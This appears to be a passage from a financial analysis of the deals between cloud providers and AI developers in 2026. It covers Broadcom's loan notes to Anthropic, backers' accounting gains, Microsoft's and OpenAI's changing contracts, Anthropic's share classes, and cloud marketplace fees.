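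The suppliers also take a risk, because the minimum commitments may not cover the cost of what they build. Anthropic announced an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, building all of it would cost $190 billion up front, while Anthropic's minimum commitment is $110 billion. Amazon's own chips may make its data centers cheaper than that, and it can build less than the maximum. If it builds all five gigawatts, it probably needs Anthropic to spend well above the minimum or other customers to buy the remaining capacity.

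### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is even more circular, since the money it lends never leaves Broadcom. Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. That is about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPU capacity.

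The loan is made through notes, which are written promises to repay. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent for the chips every quarter. Under the contract Rijo describes, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes in place of that rent but can never draw the loan in cash.

Interest works the same way. The rate is 9 percent a year, and Anthropic does not pay it in cash. Each quarter Broadcom adds 2.25 percent to the debt, so in later quarters Anthropic owes interest on the earlier interest as well. A debt of D at a yearly rate r grows after n quarters to

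D × (1 + r/4)ⁿ

For example, $1 billion borrowed at 9 percent interest, compounded quarterly, would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years. Notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry a 13 percent rate, at which $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion over the same period. If Anthropic used the whole $42 billion in 20 equal quarterly notes at 9 percent, it would owe about $52 billion when it issued the last one.

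The Broadcom notes are an expensive form of credit. The lenders behind Anthropic's TPU data centers charged 5.75 percent with Broadcom's protection and 8.5 percent without it. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, which would justify a lower rate than those lenders charged, since they had no prospect of becoming shareholders. However, the notes let Anthropic delay the cash payments until it has had time to earn revenue from the chips.

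The credit may also be hard to use in a crisis. Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the notes to cover them. It had already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026.

Anthropic may never need much of the $42 billion. The agreement took effect on March 31, 2026, before Anthropic's $65 billion funding round and stock market listing, and the company did not expect to issue any notes before it listed. It could now pay the rent directly with the cash it has raised since, which would usually be cheaper than issuing notes.

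The offer helped Broadcom secure a very large order. Anthropic should become its biggest customer for computing chips in 2027, when Broadcom expects about $115 billion in revenue from AI chips. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom was following Nvidia, which had been using its balance sheet to support chip sales.

### What the backers earn

Microsoft earned $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year ending June 2026. In the next quarter alone it earned $10 billion, about 11 percent of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than it earned from each of Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows licenses and Surface devices.

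Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in that fiscal year was about twice the $11.7 billion it had paid into the company by the end of 2025. Most of what OpenAI pays Microsoft must therefore now come from OpenAI's customers and other investors, rather than from Microsoft's own investment. Microsoft also had to build the data centers, so its profit from OpenAI was smaller than this revenue.

Microsoft has accounted for its stake in OpenAI using the equity method, under which an investor with a large stake records its share of the other company's profits or losses. OpenAI's losses therefore reduced Microsoft's profit even as OpenAI's purchases added to its revenue. Microsoft reported that the investment lowered its net income by $939 million in the last quarter of 2024. A year later, in the quarter when the companies signed a new agreement and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, the investment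 raised net income by $7.6 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it lowered net income by only $14 million (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive told investors in October 2025 that the company had "roughly 10Xed our investment", a gain far larger than any in those quarterly figures.

Amazon and Google have recorded far more profit on Anthropic. They update the value of their shares when a new funding round sets a price. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion, more than half of its profit before tax. Amazon had invested its first $8 billion through convertible notes, and turning some of them into preferred stock that quarter helped trigger the gain, as Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) describes. About $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the same quarter came from stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic,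 Roytburg reports.

Amazon's income from outside its operations was even larger in the second quarter, at $53.4 billion, mostly from revaluing Anthropic. Its operating income was $27.5 billion, according to *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings* (Thrift, 2026). In the third quarter, Amazon's operating profit was 61 percent higher than a year earlier, but its net income fell slightly, mainly because the year-earlier quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

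When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares. Lichtenberg values these stakes at $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price of $83. The two companies had invested about $51 billion, so their combined paper gain was roughly $260 billion. This excludes notes that Amazon has not yet converted. Full conversion would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6 percent and add about $128 billion at the offer price, but Amazon can convert the notes only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. By December 4 the shares were trading 45 percent above the offer price, so the two stakes were worth nearly $450 billion if neither company had sold.

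Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, says in Roytburg's article that the accounting for these gains follows the rules, but he finds it odd that Google and Amazon can influence the value of something they already own. When either company invests more in Anthropic or supplies it with more computing, this may help raise Anthropic's valuation, which also raises the value of that company's existing stake.

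The criticism was fair while private funding rounds set the price, but it is weaker now. Financial investors led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, and the shares have traded publicly since November. Even so, some of Anthropic's suppliers took part in the listing. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement at the offer price, about a quarter of the $107 billion Anthropic raised. All seven are cloud or chip companies that stand to profit when AI developers buy more computing.

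A company can't spend a paper gain on data centers unless it sells the shares or borrows against them. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the year to September 2026, mostly because of its investment in AI. Its gains on Anthropic greatly increased its reported profit over that period but brought in no cash by themselves.

### Does the loop inflate demand?

Critics worry that these deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is. If a cloud provider invests in a startup and gets the money back as revenue, the provider's sales grow even if nobody wants the startup's products. Investors may read that growth as evidence of demand, and the provider may build more data centers in response. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the market was making "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

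The order books look concentrated. AWS had $578 billion in unfilled orders, according to 鲍's account of Amazon's October 2026 call with investors, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If Amazon counts all of OpenAI's $138 billion and Anthropic's $110 billion in commitments, two companies it has invested in account for 43 percent of that total. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because both have already used some of the computing. At Microsoft, new commercial bookings more than doubled in the quarter to September 2025 because of OpenAI's commitments, according to VectorShift.

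The cloud providers reply that customers are waiting for everything they build. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). This alone does not answer the critics, because Anthropic and OpenAI are two of those customers. Amazon also said that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on its Bedrock marketplace as a year before, though it did not give the amount in dollars. This figure is more useful because most of these companies do not rely on an AI startup's fundraising for their budgets.

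One direct test of the charge is to compare each developer's compute bill with what its customers pay. Anthropic passes for now, since its third-quarter revenue was well above its compute bill. Some of that revenue may still be circular, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both customers and investors, but their share would have to be very large to change the result. The test will get harder to pass because Anthropic's commitments run into the 2030s and many of its customers can leave at short notice.

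OpenAI does much worse on the same test. In the third quarter, its revenue was about $10 billion, and Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was about the same. OpenAI also had to pay for staff, research and other cloud providers. Its operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Investors had to cover most of that loss, and some of them sell computing to OpenAI.

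Rapid growth could close that gap, so reports in early December 2026 that OpenAI's growth had stalled drew much attention. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes this partly to customers' poor opinion of its latest model. According to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, OpenAI had reportedly expected in October to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. The article also puts OpenAI's expected cash use at $45 billion in 2026, 80 percent above its forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027.

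New funding has also become harder to raise. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6. OpenAI hopes to list its shares in 2027. A listing would oblige Amazon to invest whatever remains of its $35 billion, so a delay could deprive OpenAI of that money as well as the proceeds from selling shares.

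These reports are consistent with real demand for OpenAI's products. Annualized revenue of $50 billion is nearly four times its 2025 revenue, and ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users. The company told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly. The annualized figure was also flat for only two months, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates it. A person familiar with its finances said that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at the current rate if OpenAI can spend all of it. But OpenAI signed its compute commitments expecting much faster growth than it had in October and November.

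A backer in that position would have to resell the capacity, as the provider in the FTC study planned to do. It would find buyers in late 2026, since Anthropic alone spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at high prices. But that is only half of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI in the same period. If OpenAI cut its orders sharply, a great deal of capacity would come onto the market at once, probably when other customers were also becoming more cautious. Microsoft might then have to accept a much lower price, as in the half-price row of the example. A provider could reasonably ignore that risk with a small startup, but less easily with a partner that brings in 11 percent of its revenue.

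## Control without majority ownership

A cloud provider that has invested billions of dollars in a developer and built data centers for it has good reason to want a say in what the developer does. None of Microsoft, Amazon and Google owns a majority of OpenAI or Anthropic. Their influence comes from contractual rights and from the developers' continuing need for computing and money.

### The rights a backer can obtain

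The most direct right is a seat on the board, which gives a backer a vote on hiring and dismissing the chief executive and on approving the budget and major deals. A board observer attends the meetings and usually sees the same papers as the directors but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI for several months. FTC staff note that before then the two companies shared a director for more than three years. He was Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of Inflection, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

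Some contracts let a backer express its views to the developer without holding a board seat. In at least one of the partnerships that FTC staff studied, the cloud provider's executives could consult with or advise the developer. At least one also required the developer to give its backer advance notice of important decisions. According to the staff, the backers used these rights to varying degrees. Advance notice is much weaker than a veto, but it gives the backer time to object before the developer acts.

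Exclusivity limits what a developer can do with other companies. It can cover the computing the developer buys, the models it sells, or both. A milder version is parity, which requires the developer to treat its backer at least as well as anyone else. One partnership effectively made the developer wait to release a new model through its own API until the model was on its partner's cloud.

A right of first refusal lets a backer take any deal the developer is about to make with someone else, on the same terms. Suppose a developer wants to buy $10 billion of computing and a rival cloud provider makes the best offer. The backer can match the offer and take the order. The rival wins only if the backer declines, and the backer, which knows the developer's needs well, will tend to decline when the price is too low to be profitable. A rival that understands this may bid cautiously or not at all.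 The developer is formally free to look for other suppliers but may find few willing to bid.

A license to the developer's technology lets the backer put the models in its own products and, in some cases, study how the developer made them. If the partnership breaks down, the backer can keep offering the models without the developer's help, which leaves the developer with less to bargain with. One provider in the FTC study described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive.

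A backer can also gain influence by holding back part of its money. It has more influence if it can freely decide whether to invest again, because the developer then has a reason to keep the backer content while it still needs the money. If the contract instead sets a revenue target, the backer has to pay once the developer reaches the target, even if it dislikes the developer's other decisions.

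### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI has included nearly all of these rights at one time or another. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and in January 2023 the companies confirmed that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. OpenAI gave Microsoft all of its cloud business and a license to its models in return for money and a supercomputer that no other developer could use, at a time when it had few other ways to get either.

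Microsoft had no control over OpenAI's board. A nonprofit governed the company, and its directors did not answer to investors. Microsoft was entitled to part of OpenAI's profits, up to a limit that FTC staff, citing press reports, put at $92 billion.

The weakness of Microsoft's formal position became clear on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

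Three days later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Altman returned as chief executive within a week of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

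During the crisis, Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft also had the people, the computing and the data. He was negotiating at the time and had reason to sound confident, but Microsoft did have the license and the data centers. Together with the job offers, they meant that the board could not keep OpenAI's work from Microsoft by refusing to give in. If the staff had left, the board would have governed a company with almost no employees, and Microsoft, its main supplier, could have continued the work without it.

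Sam Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI is the best evidence that a backer without a vote can affect who runs a developer, but Microsoft was only one source of pressure on the board. The employees wanted Altman back, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company's survival. Other investors were also lobbying for his return. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to leave much more believable, though they might have made the threat anyway.

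After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining whether its influence over OpenAI amounted to a merger. Microsoft lost little by doing so. According to FTC staff, a company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders.

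Exclusivity was also becoming a problem for both companies, because OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than Microsoft was ready to build. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere but kept a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft take any order it wanted.

### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft also had to agree before OpenAI could change its corporate structure. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which can issue ordinary shares but must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. SoftBank and other investors had made some of their funding conditional on the change. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) describes the talks with Microsoft, which took nearly a year, as the main obstacle. Because that funding depended on Microsoft's consent, Microsoft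 could ask for a great deal in return.

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of its restructuring on October 28. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company, a stake valued at roughly $135 billion. Returns on the shares are not capped, and the stake was already worth more than the $92 billion at which Microsoft's profits from OpenAI had reportedly been capped. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company.

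OpenAI made its $250 billion commitment to Azure in the same agreement, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing. OpenAI could now choose other suppliers, but it still had to spend that sum with Microsoft. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that Microsoft had traded exclusivity that it "was struggling to meet anyway" for long-term access to OpenAI's technology.

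That access had previously depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it had publicly defined as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. Under the old contract, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI, and its decision could end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would announce AGI too early, based on a model that was very good but not AGI.

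The AGI clause was valuable to OpenAI even if OpenAI never invoked it. Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into Office and selling them through Azure, so it had a strong reason to avoid a dispute that might end with a declaration of AGI. OpenAI also had reason to be careful, because it relied on Microsoft's data centers and a doubtful declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit.

The October agreement removed most of this leverage in two ways. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim of AGI, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 even if the panel did so. A verified claim would still have ended several other rights:

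- Microsoft's exclusive license and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through an API
- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under their revenue share, a contractual percentage of sales
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end after 2030

Each company also shed some older restrictions. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted Microsoft as well as OpenAI. It could use OpenAI's technology to do so, within computing limits far above what leading models then used. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, release certain open-weight models, and sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud. Ordinary business decisions like these had previously required Microsoft's agreement.

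Microsoft got better contract terms than OpenAI in October 2025. It gave up a right to supply computing that it could not fully use, and it gained a long license, protection against an early declaration of AGI and a large, uncapped stake. OpenAI mainly gained permission to become a company that could raise much more money, and new investors soon strengthened its position against Microsoft.

### The April 2026 agreement

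The October terms still made Azure the only cloud on which customers could reach OpenAI's models through an API. OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon, which let AWS distribute the Frontier platform, raised doubts about that arrangement. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, recalls that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action. OpenAI had also been using Google's cloud since a deal the previous summer. In Foley's view, Microsoft seemed to be approving what was already happening with the new agreement of April 27.

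OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud under the terms it announced (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. New products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

The companies also changed the payments between them. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before through 2030, up to a total limit that the companies did not publish. If OpenAI's sales grow quickly, it will reach the limit early and keep more of its later revenue. Otherwise, the payments may continue through 2030.

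These payments no longer depend on AGI, so OpenAI can't save money by claiming AGI early and Microsoft can't keep more by disputing the claim. Foley takes the AGI clause to be gone. It clearly no longer applies to the payments, but the April announcement does not mention Microsoft's access to research methods, so the expert panel may still matter for that access.

The table shows how the main terms changed.

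| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's purchases of computing | Azure only, then Microsoft's right of first refusal | Any supplier, with $250 billion more for Azure | Any supplier, with Azure as primary cloud |
| Sales of models through an API | Azure exclusivity | Azure exclusivity until AGI | Any cloud, Azure first |
| Microsoft's license | Exclusive, at risk from AGI | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
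| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Revenue share | Revenue share until AGI | Revenue share through 2030, with a total limit |
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI | Expert panel | No effect on payments |

OpenAI gained more from the April agreement than Microsoft. It could reach companies that buy their software through Amazon or Google, and it knew when its payments to Microsoft would end. Microsoft no longer had to make its own payments to OpenAI or worry that a technical milestone would end its income. It also kept its shares, so it still benefits when OpenAI sells more through a rival cloud.

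Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, saw the change partly as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead anymore. His colleague David Berry thought Microsoft had the better position, because it could now choose the best models from any developer, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers. Microsoft was already working with Anthropic. But Berry's argument leaves out how much Microsoft had come to depend on OpenAI as a customer, whose orders would be harder to replace than its models. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion in unfilled cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

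Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported on July 28 that Microsoft and OpenAI had "revised their partnership again". Every term in the article matches the April announcement, including the license through 2032, sales on any cloud and the limit on payments through 2030. The article appears to be a late account of the April agreement and is not good evidence of a further change.

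### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic took investment from two competing cloud providers without giving either of them voting rights. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, which separate voting rights from the right to share in the company's value.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
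| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which generally convert to Class A only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The two companies therefore cannot gain votes by holding the shares longer.

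The trust is run by trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Their job is to help the company balance profit against its public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They choose most of the directors. The founders hold a single Class F share that lets them elect the other directors and decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on.

The overlap between these two powers favors the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Rijo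 found in the exhibits to the filing that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

The founders' share matters more than the backers' lack of votes. Even if every Class N share had one vote, like the shares the public can buy, Amazon could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. It owns about 14.5 percent of the company, but all ordinary shares together have only 49.9 percent of the vote, so Amazon would have about 7 percent.

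Some companies in the FTC study recognized that a cloud provider might one day buy its AI partner. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. At Anthropic, the trust has chosen most of the board, and the founders hold a majority of the shareholder vote. A backer therefore cannot buy the company unless the board and the founders agree, however many shares it owns.

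### Amazon's 12 percent limit

Amazon holds Anthropic convertible notes with a face value of $6.2 billion, which convert into 1.84 billion Class N shares at about $3.37 a share, according to capefearadvisors' analysis of the final prospectus. Amazon can convert them only while its stake in Anthropic is 12 percent or less, but it held 14.6 percent after the listing.

The two percentages probably use different totals. Amazon had 1.94 billion shares after the listing, or 14.6 percent of the 13.22 billion outstanding. It got 293 million of those shares by converting notes at the listing. Without them, it would have had 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4 percent of the same total. If the limit were based on that total, Amazon would already have been above it and could not have converted any notes.

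The contract therefore probably counts some shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those that employees can claim through stock options. If Amazon converted notes until it reached exactly 12 percent, the total would be

1.936 billion ÷ 0.12 = 16.1 billion shares

The 16.1 billion figure is plausible, but it is inferred from the share counts and not stated in the contract. When capefearadvisors added up every share that Anthropic's plans and contracts could create, it reached 18.1 billion.

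Anthropic completed the offering on November 20, and the underwriters used their full option to buy another 147 million shares (Anthropic 2026). This reduced Amazon's holding slightly, to about 14.5 percent of the shares outstanding.

Amazon still has notes that would convert into 1.55 billion more shares. At the end of each quarter, it can convert as many as the 12 percent limit allows, and Anthropic must repay in cash any notes left when they mature. Amazon can convert more when Anthropic issues new shares, but converting all the notes this way would take a long time. Anthropic's total would have to grow from about 16 billion shares to 29 billion for all of Amazon's shares to stay under the limit. Amazon can convert the notes faster by selling shares, since each one it sells allows it to convert another.

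The limit restricts how much of Anthropic Amazon can own at one time more than how much it can earn from its investment. It is also partly voluntary, since Amazon "has elected not to waive" it, according to the prospectus. Google had a limit too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a contract capped Google's stake at 15 percent, and Google owned a little over 13 percent after the listing.

### Influence without votes

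Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic give them no formal way to choose its leaders or block its decisions. They can still have influence, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in November 2023 without having a vote there.

Lichtenberg compares the Anthropic stakes to Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which was then in serious trouble. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting shares. As part of the same settlement, Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers, and Microsoft promised to keep producing Office for them for five years. Microsoft got what it wanted from Apple through the contract, so voting rights would have added little.

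Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its prospectus. It says Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that any backer has misused its position. But Anthropic also describes a specific risk, that cloud providers may give priority to their own computing needs or to those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, has now invested in OpenAI.

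A supplier can use this kind of influence without making a threat. When Anthropic decides which chips to design its software for and where to release a product first, it knows that it will soon need more capacity from the same companies. An outsider would struggle to tell a favor to a backer from an ordinary business choice.

Amazon's funding gives it another source of influence. Its quarterly report describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering computing, as capefearadvisors notes. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, in May 2029. When Anthropic can borrow therefore depends partly on Amazon's progress in building data centers, and a delay would leave Anthropic with less computing and less credit at the same time. Google can instead make $30 billion conditional on Anthropic's revenue, which gives Google little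 power over individual decisions but rewards Anthropic for growing quickly.

The backers are restrained mainly by the money they would lose if they hurt Anthropic. Counting its unconverted notes, Amazon has a claim on about 23 percent of the company. If Amazon held back chips and Anthropic's market value fell by $100 billion, Amazon would lose about $23 billion on paper, more than twice what it receives in an average year under Anthropic's minimum commitment. It might also lose later orders to Google or Microsoft. A threat to cut Anthropic off would therefore be hard to believe, but pressing for something smaller, such as better terms in the next contract, would cost Amazon much less.

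Having several backers also makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them. In 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and held a license to its technology. Anthropic buys from three large, competing cloud providers, and none of them could easily take over its staff and models the way Microsoft was ready to take over OpenAI's.

This kind of influence also changes with the developer's finances. A backer's money gives it the most power when the developer is short of cash, and Anthropic is not. Its share sales in November alone raised about $119.5 billion before fees, including the extra shares that the underwriters bought. A backer's threat to withhold money would therefore have little effect on Anthropic in late 2026. A late delivery of chips would be more serious, because even with its cash, Anthropic cannot build a large data center in much less than two years.

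## Selling through a backer that also competes

Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for customers as well as chips. All three sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces and also offer their customers models of their own. Sales through these marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*.

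### One sale on a marketplace

Suppose a bank keeps its data on AWS and wants Claude to summarize loan applications. It selects Claude from the models on Bedrock and connects its software to it. AWS counts the tokens the bank uses and adds the charge to the bank's monthly cloud bill. When the bank pays, AWS keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

The fee averaged about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, when Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion. Reuters calculated the average from a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

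The provider also earns money from the computing that each sale requires. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which, for every $100 the bank pays, the developer buys $40 of computing from the same provider to serve it.

| For each $100 the customer pays | Sold through the marketplace | Sold directly |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's fee | $16 | $0 |
| Computing bought from the provider | $40 | $40 |
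| Left for the developer | $44 | $60 |

The provider receives $56 from the marketplace sale and $40 from the direct sale. The developer must pay for training and staff out of what is left.

The provider bills the customer, so it also receives the customer's money first. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60 percent of it, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Anthropic warned that disputes over these payments or delays in receiving them could hurt its cash flow, even where it has its own contract with the customer. The company could easily survive a late payment now, but it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025.

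### Why companies buy and sell this way

A large company may take months to approve a new supplier, because its lawyers and security staff have to check the contract and how the supplier handles data. It has already done most of this work for its cloud provider. Buying a model through its cloud account also avoids a separate bill. Some companies have committed to spending a minimum amount with their provider, and model purchases can count toward it.

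The main benefit for the developer is reach. 龙 reports that Anthropic describes its marketplace sales as a competitive advantage in its prospectus, because the three cloud providers' sales networks reach more customers than any one company could easily reach alone. In April 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic has signed a massive deal with Google and Broadcom*. OpenAI became free to offer its models on all three under its April agreement with Microsoft.

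The fee also suits a developer that is short of money, because the developer pays it only after making a sale but must pay its own sales staff whether or not they sell anything. Business customers matter especially to Anthropic because it has no plan to sell advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

Whether a marketplace is worth its fee depends on how many of its customers would have come anyway. In the example, the developer keeps $44 from a marketplace sale and $60 from a direct one. If it left the marketplace and a share *s* of those customers followed it, it would keep $60 × *s* for each sale it used to make there. Leaving would pay only if

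60 × *s* > 44, or *s* > 73%

The developer would also have to hire people to find and bill these customers, so the real threshold is higher. A little-known startup could hardly expect three quarters of its marketplace customers to follow it if it left, so a fee of 16 percent was probably a good deal for Anthropic in its early years. A famous company with its own sales staff needs the marketplace less.

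### Anthropic's marketplace sales

Some reports give the marketplace share of Anthropic's revenue as 48 percent instead of 44. Both figures are correct but cover different periods. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48 percent for the first half of 2026. Nolan reported that Anthropic's first public filing, on October 26, had results only to the end of June, and that an amended version added the third quarter.

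Based on the two percentages, marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion of the $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half, and about $14.6 billion of the $33.3 billion for the nine months. The difference is $6.8 billion, or about 40 percent of third-quarter revenue. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 39 to 42 percent.

| Period | Revenue | Marketplace share | Marketplace sales |
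|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 (estimate) | $17.0 billion | 40% | $6.8 billion |

The 2025 figures cover only Amazon and Google, and those for 2026 include Microsoft.

The share rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, then fell in the third quarter of 2026. Marketplace sales kept growing, but Anthropic's other sales grew faster, reaching about $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that Anthropic can now find many customers without the cloud providers' help.

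Anthropic also has a stronger reason to look for them, because the fees seem to have risen sharply. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that the fees were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Total fees for the half must have been at least that much, so they were at least about 35 percent of marketplace sales, more than twice the 2025 rate.

Anthropic may have agreed to higher rates, or the $2.7 billion may include other payments to the same partners. A fee based on the developer's profit would also have risen, because Anthropic's margins improved greatly over that year. If the fee in the example were $35, the developer would keep $25 from a marketplace sale. It would then earn more by leaving the marketplace if at least 42 percent of the customers followed, not counting the cost of extra sales staff.

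### Counting the sale in full or in part

Anthropic counts the full price of a marketplace sale as revenue and records the provider's fee as a sales and marketing cost. It could instead count only what it receives after the fee. In the example with a $16 fee, this would reduce its revenue from $100 to $84. It would still have $44 left, but that would be 52 percent of revenue instead of 44 percent.

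Under US accounting rules, whether a company counts the full sale or only its share as revenue depends on whether it is the principal, meaning the company that controls the service before the customer gets it. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. Patience (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that OpenAI has treated Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure and has counted only its own cut, about 20 cents per dollar. He considers both choices defensible.

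The 20-cent figure probably describes OpenAI's older sales better than its current ones, because Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue under their April 2026 agreement. The figure is also a poor guide to how much of Anthropic's revenue is "real", since Anthropic received about 84 cents of each marketplace dollar in 2025.

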